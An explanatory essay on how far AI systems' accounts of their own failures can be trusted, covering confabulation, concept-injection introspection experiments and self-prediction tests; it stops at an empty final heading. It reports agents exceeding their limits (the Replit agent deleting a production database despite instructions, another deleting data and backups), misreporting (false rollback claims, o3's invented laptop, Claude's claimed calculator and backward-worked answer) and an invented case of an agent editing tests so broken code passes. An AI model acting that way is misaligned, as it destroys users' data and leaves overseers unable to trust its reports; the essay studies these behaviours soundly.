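# How reliable are AI systems' accounts of their own failures, and people's interpretations of them?

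## What an AI system can draw on when it explains a failure

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about themselves. If a model gets a sum wrong and the user asks why, it will nearly always give a reason. So will an agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, search the web or edit files over many steps. Such an answer is a self-report, a term that covers anything a model says about its own behaviour, reasons, beliefs or internal states. Self-reports attract the most attention after a failure, meaning an error, a breakdown, a forbidden action or an output that the makers did not intend. People want to know what went wrong, and they can ask the model directly. In 2025, a user asked a coding agent made by Replit what had happened after it deleted a live database.

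Researchers disagree about how much a model's explanation of its own failure is worth. Some regard these explanations as confabulation, meaning that the model makes up a sincere-sounding account that fits the failure but isn't based on information about the real cause. Others think models can sometimes introspect, or produce a report that depends on the internal state it describes and could not come from outside evidence alone. Much of the disagreement is about what information a model can access when it answers.

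### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token, partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs. Oregon State University's *Exploration 5.1*, a teaching page on the limits of AI, describes everything between input and output as "just a series of learned transformations".

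In a transformer, the usual design, these transformations run through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding to a running list of numbers at every position in the text. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and another part reworks the information at its own position and often supplies facts. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, and most of what happens in them never appears in the model's output.

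Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that govern its computation, until it predicts well how novels, forum threads, news stories and computer code continue. The resulting base model can continue any text but has no settled personality. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting a story requires some understanding of the people in it, so a base model learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues and reinforcing the replies they prefer. The paper treats the result as a character, "the Assistant", whose lines the model writes much as an author would.

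On that account, an assistant asked to explain itself gives the explanation that the character would plausibly give. Sometimes the character describes itself as if it were human. In one case that Marks and colleagues mention, OpenAI's o3 reported running code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory covers. But even if it is only partly right, it raises a problem for self-reports, because pre-training rewards likely explanations, and the explanations in the training text are overwhelmingly by people about what people did.

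### What happens after "why did you do that?"

Suppose an agent has just deleted the wrong folder and the user asks why in a follow-up question. The software adds the question to the conversation so far and runs the model on all of it, and the model generates an answer one token at a time, as before. No separate routine looks up the cause. Sarkar (2024), who argues that language models cannot explain themselves, describes the explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". That is correct, but it doesn't specify what information the new execution can use.

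The richest source is the transcript, the full record of the session, which includes the model's text, its actions and their results. Most current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before an answer or an action, and the model can reread it if it is still in the transcript. Whether it is still there depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a technical guide to Claude, some models (such as Opus 4.5 and later Opus models) keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while others keep only the reasoning from the current turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes a scheme that drops the reasoning between turns. From GPT-5.6 on, developers can choose whether to keep it, according to OpenRouter's *ReasoningContext*. Users usually can't tell whether the model still has its earlier reasoning, because neither company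 shows the raw text. They see at most a summary, and in Anthropic's case a different model writes it.

An AI system has less to draw on in long tasks. When a session grows longer than the model can take in, software may replace the older turns with a summary, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes. OpenAI's version produces output that people cannot read. An agent may also hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate instance with its own conversation. Anthropic passes only the subagent's final message back to the main agent, so the main agent's explanation of a subagent's mistake is secondhand. A router or a fallback can also switch models in the middle of a conversation, so the model that explains a failure may not be the one that acted. The new model often has to answer without the old one's reasoning, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains.

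Where the transcript doesn't show why a failure happened, a model can draw on its general knowledge of why programs crash, why people cut corners and what AI assistants tend to get wrong. It can build a reasonable explanation from that knowledge alone, and the explanation may even be right, although the model hasn't examined the particular failure. Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, finds that models' predictions of their own behaviour mostly amount to a theory of AI assistants in general.

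The remaining source is the activations computed over the earlier text. While a model reads the follow-up question, attention uses results of its earlier computation, which the software stores to avoid recomputing them. The common account that chatbots keep only the words from their earlier processing is therefore too simple. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the stored results as the exact internal state of the system. Later text does not alter them, so part of what the model computed around the command to delete the folder is still stored when it explains the command.

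A model can have access to information and not use it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations over an earlier turn, removed the alteration and then asked the model about it. The probability of a correct "yes" was 0.3% with the question alone and 39.9% after the model had read a document on how such access might work. A model also computes activations over all the text in a conversation, including words that someone else has written into its turns, and its explanation of those words cannot be a memory of choosing them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) presents evidence that models after post-training recognise text they generated themselves, so they can sometimes tell whether the words were their own.

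### What lies out of reach

Much of the cause of a failure usually lies outside the text the model can read. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes surprising behaviour to the interaction of training data, training goal, architecture, the surrounding system and the context of the conversation. Of these, only the context reaches the model as text. Chance also plays a part. When the software picks one token at random from several likely ones, nothing in the model explains why it picked that one.

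A model carries the results of its training in its parameters but has no record of the process, so it cannot look up which documents or rewards produced a habit. For Sarkar, this nearly rules out a true explanation, which would have to refer to things like the training data and the parameters. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews experiments in which models described a policy that they had learned only implicitly in training. In one such study, listed in *Internal experience machines*, an annotated guide to papers on the subject, researchers trained models to make risk-seeking decisions and found that the models could describe this tendency without being shown examples of their behaviour. A model may therefore be able to describe a habit without being able to explain where it came from.

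The software around a model can be just as hidden from it. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this partly to a bug shipped on March 26. The software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it kept clearing it on every turn after that. Claude continued working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen" its actions. Anthropic's engineers could read the code and still took over a week to confirm the cause. If a user had asked Claude why it was forgetful, it would have had to answer without seeing the program that was deleting its reasoning.

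In the same weeks, on April 16, Anthropic also added an instruction telling the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100. The instruction was in the model's input in plain English, and in combination with other changes it hurt the quality of the code. Weeks of testing had not revealed this effect. The engineers found it by removing lines from the instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A model can quote such an instruction word for word without being able to report its effect, because finding the effect requires comparing runs with and without the instruction.

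The model also can't see other sessions unless someone supplies them. By default, an agent built on Anthropic's software starts each session without the history of earlier ones, so if a user asks about a failure from the day before, the model has only the user's word that it happened.

### Four kinds of self-report

The agent that deleted the wrong folder might answer, "I deleted the archive folder because the disk was full. I thought it was a duplicate, and I was panicking." This answer contains four self-reports, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

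The statement that the agent deleted the archive folder is a report of an action. Both the model and the reader can verify it from the transcript, if the relevant part has survived. Models still get such reports wrong, as o3 did when it claimed to have used a laptop that didn't exist.

When an agent says it deleted a folder because the disk was full, it is making a claim about cause. The transcript may show that the disk was full, and even that the agent mentioned it, without showing that this led to the deletion. A chain of thought does not establish the cause either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. A better test is resampling, which here means running the model many times from a point just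 before the deletion, with the disk half empty. If it deletes the folder as often as it does with a full disk, the full disk was not the reason.

When an agent deletes a folder and explains, "I thought it was a duplicate," it is reporting a belief, in the limited sense of something its computation treated as true. The agent may have held that belief but deleted the folder for another reason. Reasoning written before the deletion is better evidence of what the agent believed and why it acted than anything it writes after being reprimanded. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's activations instead of its words, can sometimes provide a further check.

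A model's claim that it panicked is a report of the state it was in, and the transcript helps least with this kind of claim. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets demanding criteria for such reports, including accuracy and grounding. A report is grounded if changing the state would change the report. A lucky guess, based on how people usually feel after deleting the wrong folder, would be accurate but not grounded. It is also a warning sign if reports change while the state of the task stays the same, as in work cited by *Don't Ask* (2026), where self-reports shifted with the framing of the context.

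Human self-reports are an imperfect standard for judging those of AI systems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that people are unreliable even about their present conscious experience, leaving aside what causes it. It also cites Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a report as a text that expresses what the subject believes about its own states, and to use other methods to check whether the description is accurate. This approach also suits AI models rather well, because it lets people use a self-report as data without first deciding whether to trust it.

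### When a report counts as evidence

A source can be wrong quite often and still be informative. What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a report is if what it says is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if true) ÷ P(report, if false)

Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so a report that the model would produce either way carries no information, however candid it sounds.

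In an invented example, an agent that repairs software takes a shortcut in 10% of its runs by editing the test so that the broken program passes. When asked afterwards, it admits the shortcut in 60% of the runs that contain one, and falsely admits to one in 5% of the runs that don't. Out of 1,000 runs, the 100 with a shortcut produce 60 admissions and the 900 clean runs produce 45. An admission raises the probability of a shortcut from 10% to about 57% (60 cases out of 105). The likelihood ratio of 12 is good, but a reader who believes every admission will be wrong about 43% of them, because clean runs are so much more common. Silence is somewhat reassuring, since it lowers the probability to about 4.5% (40 runs out of 895), but the agent still fails to mention 40% of its shortcuts.

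If shortcuts occurred in only one run out of a hundred, the same admission would raise the probability of a shortcut to only about 11%, so a reader who is wrong about how common shortcuts are will misjudge even a decent report. How the user asks matters too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user demands a confession, and the model now admits a shortcut in 90% of the bad runs and 45% of the clean ones. The user gets more true confessions than before, but the ratio of the two rates has fallen to 2, and the probability of a shortcut after a confession is now about 18%.

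Warwick Business School notes that human justifications, too, are often plausible stories that people construct after the fact, and that conversation works anyway because listeners probe, challenge and check for consistency. Assessing an AI system's account of a failure therefore means judging both how good the account is, given what the model could draw on when it produced it, and how well the reader interprets it, since the reader chose the question and brought expectations to the answer.

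## The view that such explanations are only plausible text

If a model's explanation is just more next-token prediction, it may have no more authority than anything else the model could write about the failure. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to the facts about its own processing, its explanation can't reflect them, even when the same prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation. He thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous, because it implies some reflection. He calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

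That argument depends largely on its "if" clause. The stored activations could give models some access, but researchers have to test whether models use it when they explain themselves.

Sarkar's example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. It answered that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

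### Explaining things that never happened

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, ran what amounts to a control test. In a new conversation with no history, she told ChatGPT that a month earlier it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and that the board wanted an explanation. ChatGPT apologised and said it had relied too much on "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It also gave explanations for advising her to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park.

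These prompts invite a joke, and ChatGPT may have been playing along. Better evidence comes from Shane's complaint that ChatGPT had told her to plant her radishes too late in the season. It had given no such advice, but it explained that it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. That explanation would sound quite convincing to a gardener who had really received bad advice.

Shane was in effect testing how probable a report is when it is false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Her few chats are not enough to estimate that probability, but if ChatGPT explains bad advice just as readily when it gave none, its explanation is no evidence that it gave any. Shane concludes that chatbots' apologies and self-reflections are meaningless. Her test supports this for a model that has no record of the event and a user who insists that it happened, but it doesn't cover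 an agent with the transcript of a real failure in its input.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the Replit agent and had told it not to change any code without permission. According to Fortune (2025), it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, as he wrote in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

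The agent's claims were about different things. It was right about its own action: Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that it had deleted data from the production database. It was wrong about the rollback, but that claim was about Replit's software, and getting it right depended more on knowing the documentation than on introspection. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Only the claim about panic concerned the agent's own state, and neither Lemkin nor Masad offered any evidence for or against it. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

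Other users have treated such confessions as findings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by a founder who posts as lifeof_jer, describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that deleted a company's database and backups in nine seconds and then, when asked, listed the safety rules it had violated. A model can write such a list from the rules and a record of the deletion, without knowing why it broke them.

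Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave several incompatible accounts of its suspension from the social network X on August 11, 2025. The suspension lasted less than thirty minutes, according to users cited by Gizmodo. Grok told one user that it had never happened and was "likely misinformation". It told others that X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Futurism's *Grok Me This* reports that Grok also cited a glitch and "earlier incidents in July". Grok told a reporter for the news agency AFP that the cause was a July update that had loosened its filters, and it accused Musk and xAI of censoring it. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok didn't know the reason for it. X gave no official explanation.

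Grok's denial was false, and its other answers can't all be complete explanations. But the suspension took place in X's systems, so introspection could not have revealed the reason. The case is more useful for showing how to check a model's explanation. Each conversation is a separate run of the model, so a user can ask the same question in several new ones. If the answers give different causes, the model is probably making them up. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can give the same wrong explanation every time.

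### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

To check whether an explanation matches the real process, researchers need independent evidence of that process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gathered partial evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", units that often respond to a recognisable idea such as "a number ending in 6". They then traced how the features influenced one another in producing an answer.

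For 36 + 59, the researchers found that the model runs two calculations in parallel. In the rough one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out only the exact last digit, 5, from a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers also traced the answer within this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude hadn't switched to the school method. Its explanation was partly right, since it did use a memorised fact about 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the trace shows that it made a rough estimate of the total instead of carrying a 1.

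Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its parameters until it added correctly, by whatever method worked. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying, and nothing in that process makes its explanation match the method it uses.

The evidence for the hidden method is fairly good. The same last-digit feature appeared when the model was predicting the year in a journal citation, which requires a similar sum. When the researchers replaced it with a feature that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if these features determine the last digit of the sum. However, the researchers say their tracing gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small fraction of what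 the model does.

The researchers also compared Claude's written reasoning with its internal processing, with mixed results. When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64, as its reasoning stated. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The researchers chose these examples because they were interesting, so the results don't show how often Claude's written reasoning is accurate.

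### Tests on thousands of explanations

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' counterfactual explanations were correct. These explanations name a change to the input that would supposedly have changed the answer. A model that predicts a high risk of heart disease might add that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. People can check this claim by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

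The researchers set seven models three simple tasks: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had only two to four inputs, such as age and education, and between 1,600 and 1,920 or so possible cases. The models judged every case, so the researchers knew exactly where each model's answers changed. They then asked the models to alter each case so that their own answer would flip. An explanation was valid if the answer did flip. To find out whether the change was larger than necessary, the researchers calculated

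excess distance = d(original, proposed case) − d(original, nearest case that flips the answer)

where d measures how far apart two cases are, on a scale on which 1 is the full span of the dataset.

When the models could make any change, they nearly always flipped the answer, but with far bigger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped it every time and overshot by 16% of the span on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When it had to push a house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Anyone who knows that big houses cost more could safely give that answer, so it reveals very little about o3.

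The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, because the models tended to change too little. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest change 14.9% of the time, and no model found it more than 32% of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the failed explanations. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed explanations failed under every wording, which suggests the problem was not that its answers varied too much to have a stable boundary. The reasoning models compared distances almost perfectly in a separate test, so an inability to do this is also an unlikely cause. In the 30 chains of thought that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if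 the boundary belonged to some other model. Telling it to predict its own answer raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

These results apply directly to accounts of failures, because an agent that says it deleted a folder because the disk was full implies that it would otherwise have left the folder alone. The models in this study were poor at judging what they would have done otherwise, even with four inputs or fewer. The study gives weaker evidence about whether models have special knowledge of themselves, because it mainly compares two ways of asking. Self-prediction tests address that question more directly by comparing a model's guesses about itself with an outsider's.

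Reports of internal states need a different kind of test, since nobody has a list of the right answers. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether the reports changed in response to something that shouldn't affect them. He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejects every submission, each time for a new reason. With each action, the model had to describe its state and rate its discomfort from 1 to 7. In some runs, the model also had a tool that was supposed to clear "accumulated state" and return the model to a neutral baseline, but the tool only returned a message saying the reset was complete. In the control runs, the extra tool was a plain status check.

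After the models used the fake reset, their discomfort ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. GPT-5.1's ratings fell least, by 0.38, but they had started at about 2 and had little room to fall. In one typical pair of reports, Opus 4.5 reported being "frustrated", with a rating of 5, before the reset and "cautiously optimistic", with a rating of 3, after it. The status check had a smaller effect than the reset in all four models, and none in Opus.

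Szeider also tried to separate the possible causes. The tool's soothing description was enough to produce the full effect, even when the message that followed was neutral. When he instructed the models to ignore such language and report only on the task, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for him to tell whether its ratings fell.

The most obvious explanation is that the models wrote whatever suited a story about relief. Szeider points out that the description might instead have changed something inside the model, which the model then reported correctly, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a calmer report doesn't mean that the task is going better, which matters to anyone who uses an agent's stated mood or confidence to decide whether to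 step in.

### People do this too

Psychologists have found something very similar in humans. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), examined how well people can report the causes of their own behaviour. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers chose each one. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

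Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, and that they are right when that cause happens to be the real one. In some of their other studies, outsiders who knew only the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Claude's account of its addition fits this pattern well.

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have affected choices in the stocking study only indirectly. A shopper who goes from left to right, keeping the latest pair if it seems at least as good as the best so far, will tend to choose a pair on the right. "I thought it was the best" could then be a fair report of the last comparison. People can therefore miss an influence on their choice and still know something about how they chose.

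Defenders of self-reports can also point out that human explanations are flawed, yet people couldn't manage without them. Sarkar accepts much of this. He notes that people hardly ever explain their behaviour in terms of low-level psychology or neurology, and that their explanations still generally serve everyday purposes. A driver who ran a red light can say "I was looking at my phone" without knowing anything about neurons. By the same reasoning, a model's explanation doesn't need to mention parameters. "I took the archive for a duplicate" would be a good explanation if it were true and if that was why the agent deleted the archive.

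I think this reply defeats the demand for a mechanical explanation, but it doesn't show that models' explanations deserve the same trust as people's. The driver's account is valuable because the driver remembers the phone and the police officer wasn't in the car. When an agent explains a failure, the reader can often see the same transcript as the agent. The agent's account may save the reader hours of searching, but it adds evidence only if it draws on something that isn't in the transcript.

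### Often wrong or never informative

Sceptics tend to conflate the claim that models' explanations are often wrong with the claim that they are never informative, meaning that the model would give the same explanation whatever the real cause was. These claims need different evidence, because reports can be mostly wrong and still informative. In the invented example of the agent that edits its tests, when shortcuts were rare, about 89% of its admissions were false, yet an admission still raised the probability of a shortcut from 1% to 11%. Conversely, an agent that blames unclear instructions for every failure will be right 70% of the time if they cause 70% of failures, but its explanations won't help anyone tell one failure from another.

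The addition example shows that Claude's explanation was wrong. To show that it was also uninformative, researchers would need to find a sum that Claude does solve by carrying, and Claude would have to explain both sums in the same way. Shane's chats come closer to showing that explanations are uninformative, because she asked about events that had not happened and still got explanations.

Some of the evidence counts against the stronger claim. In Szeider's control runs, the discomfort ratings rose as the rejections increased. Between the first ten actions and those after the fortieth, the rise ranged from 0.75 points for Gemini to 2.78 for Grok. The ratings therefore gave some information about how the session was going, although anyone reading the rejections would already have known it. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which chatbots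 judged their own confidence poorly, but it advises users to treat an admission of low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

The claim that such explanations are never informative is therefore too strong. The sceptics' narrower claim is still defensible, that a model's explanation may contain nothing a well-informed outsider couldn't have worked out from the same text. Someone whose database was deleted can treat the explanation as a list of leads to check against the logs, the documentation and fresh runs. Sarkar similarly recommends warnings on self-explanations and separate tools for checking the output.

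The experiments described here fit the narrower view but can't establish it, because the researchers never changed a model's internal state while keeping the text the same and then asked the model about itself. Researchers do this in concept injection, where they insert an idea directly into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

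## The view that models have some access to their own states

Researchers who think models have some access to their own states accept that models often make up explanations, but they argue that some self-reports depend on the states they describe and that training can improve such reports. Their main evidence comes from concept injection, in which experimenters add a representation of an idea to a model's internal activations without mentioning the idea in the prompt. A model that reports the idea therefore can't simply have read about it there.

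### Injecting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the best-known injection experiments on Claude models. Anthropic first published the results in October 2025. Lindsey was also the lead author on the study of Claude's addition.

To find the activation pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations in one layer, at the last token before the reply. He did the same for other words and subtracted their average, which removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

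v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Here a stands for the recorded activations. The result, v, is a list of numbers that represents bread, at least in the sense that adding enough of it makes a model write about bread. To inject the concept, Lindsey added v to Claude's activations in the same layer while Claude was processing a text that had nothing to do with bread:

new activations = old activations + strength × v

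Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and lasted until the end of the reply, so Claude might write "bread" because of the injection, read the word in its own reply and conclude that somebody had planted it. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote a coherent reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies.

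With 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did better than the older Claude models in the study. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a "yes" from Opus 4.1 has a likelihood ratio of roughly 7 or more. A "no" is much weaker evidence, because Opus 4.1 misses most injections.

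An injection might make Claude more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with no, and found that it did not say yes more often. Claude might also say yes only because that gives it a chance to write about bread. So Lindsey tried another prompt, which told Claude it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Claude still detected 18% of the injections.

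In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The successful replies contained details that nobody can check, such as how intense the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that these may be confabulation. Claude did much worse when it didn't know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

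Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a real failure. He put the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked whether it had meant to say the word, Claude called it an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation, but injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before the word appeared. This time Claude said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, but altering them also led Claude to claim it had intended a word it hadn't chosen.

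### A particular concept or just a disturbance

In a successful trial, Claude notices that a concept has been injected and names it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that only the noticing is introspection. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen detected 54% of injections at its best layer and Llama detected 32% at its best. Neither raised a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

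"Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. If the models could detect which concept was injected, their mistakes should at least resemble it, but the wrong answers were mostly common, concrete words. Qwen's wrong answers came about 12 words into the reply, while correct answers often came later, after about 43 words for injections in one layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in later layers. The injection seems to push the model gradually towards the right word, and the model doesn't seem to recognise the concept when it detects the disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may correctly sense that something has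 affected them and then make up what it was.

Some of the yes answers are also suspect. At many layers, the models said yes just as often when the question was about a different model. Even in one of the better settings, an injection led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen still said yes more often about its own injected thoughts, so a bias towards yes doesn't fully explain its answers. In small models, this bias apparently accounts for the whole effect, as Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, though they note that much larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may be different.

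The evidence that models can identify the concept comes mainly from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who removed the injection before asking their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about it. They gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its choice from a layer just before the output. With the most favourable of 24 prompts, it identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Information about the concept was clearly still present, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that the model recognised the concept as injected.

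It is also unclear whether models can tell that the disturbance was internal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama's answers were close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may only be detecting that something is odd, whatever its source.

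*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an oddity can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change. The researchers kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten tokens and asked the model which one. Three small models from different families answered correctly in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing, although the researchers had first selected the concepts that worked best. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance. However, when the digits labelling the tokens were shuffled and nothing was injected, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

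Locating a disturbance may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple classifier that read the activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it was right 37% of the time even on an untrained version of the network with random weights. A strong disturbance is easy to detect, so a model could report it without any general ability to examine its own processing.

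The best-supported finding as of late 2026 is that several large models can report an internal disturbance much more often when there is one than when there isn't. The evidence that they recognise its content is weaker, and nobody has shown that they can reliably tell an internal disturbance from a strange prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* also calls the overall evidence that models have special access to their own states mixed. Most follow-up studies used open models smaller or older than the best current ones, so they don't establish what the best current models can do.

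### Answering or delegating

All of these experiments rely on a model's reports. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids reports by adapting a method from animal research, in which the animal can skip a trial when it is unsure. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a difficult question or passes it to a teammate whose performance it has already seen, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. If the model has access to its own confidence, it should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman knew roughly which ones those were because he had tested the model on them beforehand.

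A model could also succeed by spotting questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic and length and, for some models, their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, many models still showed a weak tendency to answer the questions they had previously got right. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation between the models' decisions and how uncertain their token probabilities had been in the earlier test reached almost 0.5, and newer models generally did better.

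This access did little to help the models in practice. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a team score higher than both its own and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models nearly always kept too many questions for themselves, which suggests that habits from post-training can override a signal of doubt. Opus 4.1 did poorly here, though it had done well at concept injection. When the prompt allowed it to explain its decisions, its explanations often contradicted one another.

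Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its answer was wrong and has to give a different one, without seeing what it said before. Because a model could change its answer by chance, Ackerman subtracted how often it did so when told only that its earlier response had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Still, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better than he could explain by random guessing, choosing implausible options or added noise.

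These games are in one way more relevant to failures than concept injection, because the uncertainty arises on its own while the model works on the question, as it might before a real mistake. When a model says it wasn't sure about an answer, it may therefore be drawing on a real signal, even if a weak one.

### Training models to describe themselves

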